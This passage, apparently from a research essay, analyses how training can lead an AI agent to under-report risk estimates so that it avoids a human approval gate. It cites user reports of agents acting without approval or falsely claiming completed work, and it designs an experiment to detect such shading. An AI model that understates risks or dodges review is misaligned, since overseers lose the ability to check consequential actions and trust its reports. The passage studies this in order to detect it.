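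The gate's threshold doesn't appear in this calculation. If the developers lowered it from 5% to 2%, an agent with a charge of 3 would learn to report 1% instead of 4%, and would still go ahead with everything below 10%. In the earlier model of human estimators, a lower threshold sent more cases to the approver because larger lies carried larger penalties. Here, nothing penalises the false figure. Scoring the agent's forecasts against outcomes would add such a penalty, but reporting 4% instead of 7% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0009.

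The result also depends on the reviewer. Suppose he approves everything, so escalation doesn't prevent any harm, and the developers still penalize the agent when harm occurs. If the agent escalates, it loses 0.3 plus the 0.21 it would have lost anyway. No penalty, however large, makes escalation worthwhile, because it applies whether or not the agent escalates. The developers could avoid this by not penalizing the agent for harm that a person approved.

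The company's loss can be larger than the agent's. If the company assigns a loss of 6 to destroyed data and minds the delay as much as the agent does, it would rather accept a loss of 0.3 from the delay than an average loss of 0.42 from the risk to the data. The agent's choice increases the company's loss by an average of 0.12 each time. Economists call this difference between what the principal wants and what the agent delivers *agency loss*.

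### No intention required

An agent can learn to report low estimates without wanting to deceive anyone. In this kind of training, it tries a task many times, and the training software makes behavior that earned more reward more likely. Suppose the agent's reports for the 7% change vary at first between 4% and 7%. The agent will lose about 21 units of reward over a hundred attempts that report 4%, because seven of them destroy data, compared with 30 over a hundred that report 7%. This difference is enough to make low reports more common.

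Training might produce the low reports in several ways. The agent might work out that the risk is 7% and then write 4%. Or it might stop looking for signs of danger, such as an out-of-date backup, so that its own analysis supports 4%. The second is more like a human estimator's motivated judgement, and is harder to catch because nothing in the agent's working contradicts the report.

An agent that has learned to overlook old backups may report 4% even when no approval is required, which makes the honest estimate harder to establish. We would have to compare its reports with those of a copy from before the training, or with actual outcomes.

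Rare harms make the problem worse. With a charge of 6, an honest report is better on average for the 7% change, since going ahead brings an expected charge of 0.42. But in about 48% of batches of ten attempts, going ahead will cause no harm, and the low report will seem to have no downside. This should average out over enough attempts, but it may not if developers use few attempts or if the training software limits how much one very bad result can change the agent.

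All of this is deduced rather than observed. Real training rewards many things at once, sometimes including honesty, and an agent that learned from other tasks to describe risks accurately may keep doing so under an approval threshold. Training that rewarded only finishing the task could also leave an agent with a habit of understating risks.

### What users report about AI agents

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a language model to find 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample by hand and found that the model's labels were about 95% accurate, but that it had missed about a third of the failures.

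The failures included agents that took consequential actions without approval, which is the closest example here of a failure to escalate. Other agents falsely claimed to have done something. Posts like these show that such failures happen but not how often, because people are more likely to write about an agent that deleted their files than about one that asked first. They also don't show why the agent failed. It may have judged the action safe, misunderstood its instructions or never had a clear rule about when to ask.

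In a second study, 73 experienced users rated possible failures, and the ones they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but suppose they are right, and developers notice 90% of minor harms and only 25% of severe ones. In the example, the penalty would then have to be about 6.7 for a minor harm and 24 for a severe one, even before allowing for how much worse the severe harm is. Using the same penalty for both would teach the agent to understate the more serious risks.

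Mittal and colleagues also describe research by Pochampally and others, who found that users often regret delegating a task when the agent exceeds its authority, even if they rate the result as successful. A developer who rewards only the final result would count these cases as successes and so reward the agent for not asking.

There is less evidence on whether agents are biased when they assess their own work. Huang and Zhou cite a 2024 study in which language models couldn't reliably correct their own answers without outside feedback. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a model that misses its own errors may overstate a risk as easily as understate one.

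We also can't tell from users' reports whether agents estimate risk accurately. To find out, someone would have to record the agent's stated chance of harm before many actions and then count the harms. A company could do this with its own logs, at least for actions that went ahead. Agents have sometimes evaded the controls developers placed on them, which is more serious than a low estimate and can happen without any approval threshold.

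### An experiment that varies the threshold

No published experiment appears to have changed only an AI agent's approval threshold and measured the effect on its estimates. Such an experiment would be much easier to run than a similar one with military officers, because researchers can give the same agent the same task hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts.

The researchers could build a simulated company and set the true chance that each database change destroys data. The agent would have to work out the risk from clues such as the age of the last backup and the number of other programs that use the data. They would then assign each attempt at random to one of four conditions:

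| Condition | What the agent learns about the threshold |
|---|---|
| No gate | It must report a figure, but nothing depends on it |
| Gate at 5% | A person reviews any change reported at 5% or more, which takes time |
| Gate at 10% | The same, from 10% |
| Label at 5% | The log marks reports of 5% or more in a different colour, with no other effect |

Changes with a true risk of 7% would be the most informative. An agent that shades its estimates should report about 4% when the gate is at 5%, but about 7% when the gate is at 10%, because it can then be honest and still go ahead. The coloured label tests whether an agent drifts towards 5% merely because its instructions mention that number. If reports fall as much with the label as with the gate, the cause isn't a wish to avoid review, or whatever in the agent corresponds to one.

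If 20% of reports on these changes give estimates below 5% without a gate, and 30% do with the gate at 5%, the researchers would need about 300 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should spread these attempts over many different tasks and several agents, because a difference found on a single task might be due only to how that task was worded.

The agent should also have a way to make the change safer, such as taking a fresh backup that cuts the true risk from 7% to 3%. Because the researchers know the true risk, they can tell whether a low estimate reflects the backup or understates the risk. Nobody could make that distinction from the records of air strikes in Iraq. The researchers could also have a second agent, with no task of its own to finish, estimate the risk of the same changes.

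A larger version would test the effect of training. The researchers would train three copies of one agent, one with a gate at 2%, one with a gate at 5% and one without a gate, using penalties of 3 for harm and 0.3 for escalation. If the derivation is right, both gated copies will learn to escalate only changes with a true risk above 10%. If the copy with the 2% gate escalates more than the one with the 5% gate, something is limiting how far it will misreport, perhaps honesty it learned elsewhere.

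The researchers would then remove the gates and ask all three copies for estimates again. A copy that still reports 4% for the 7% changes has learned to underestimate the risk, and removing its threshold won't make it accurate again. A report of 7% would be weaker evidence that a copy is still honest, because an agent may behave differently in a simulation it recognises as a test.
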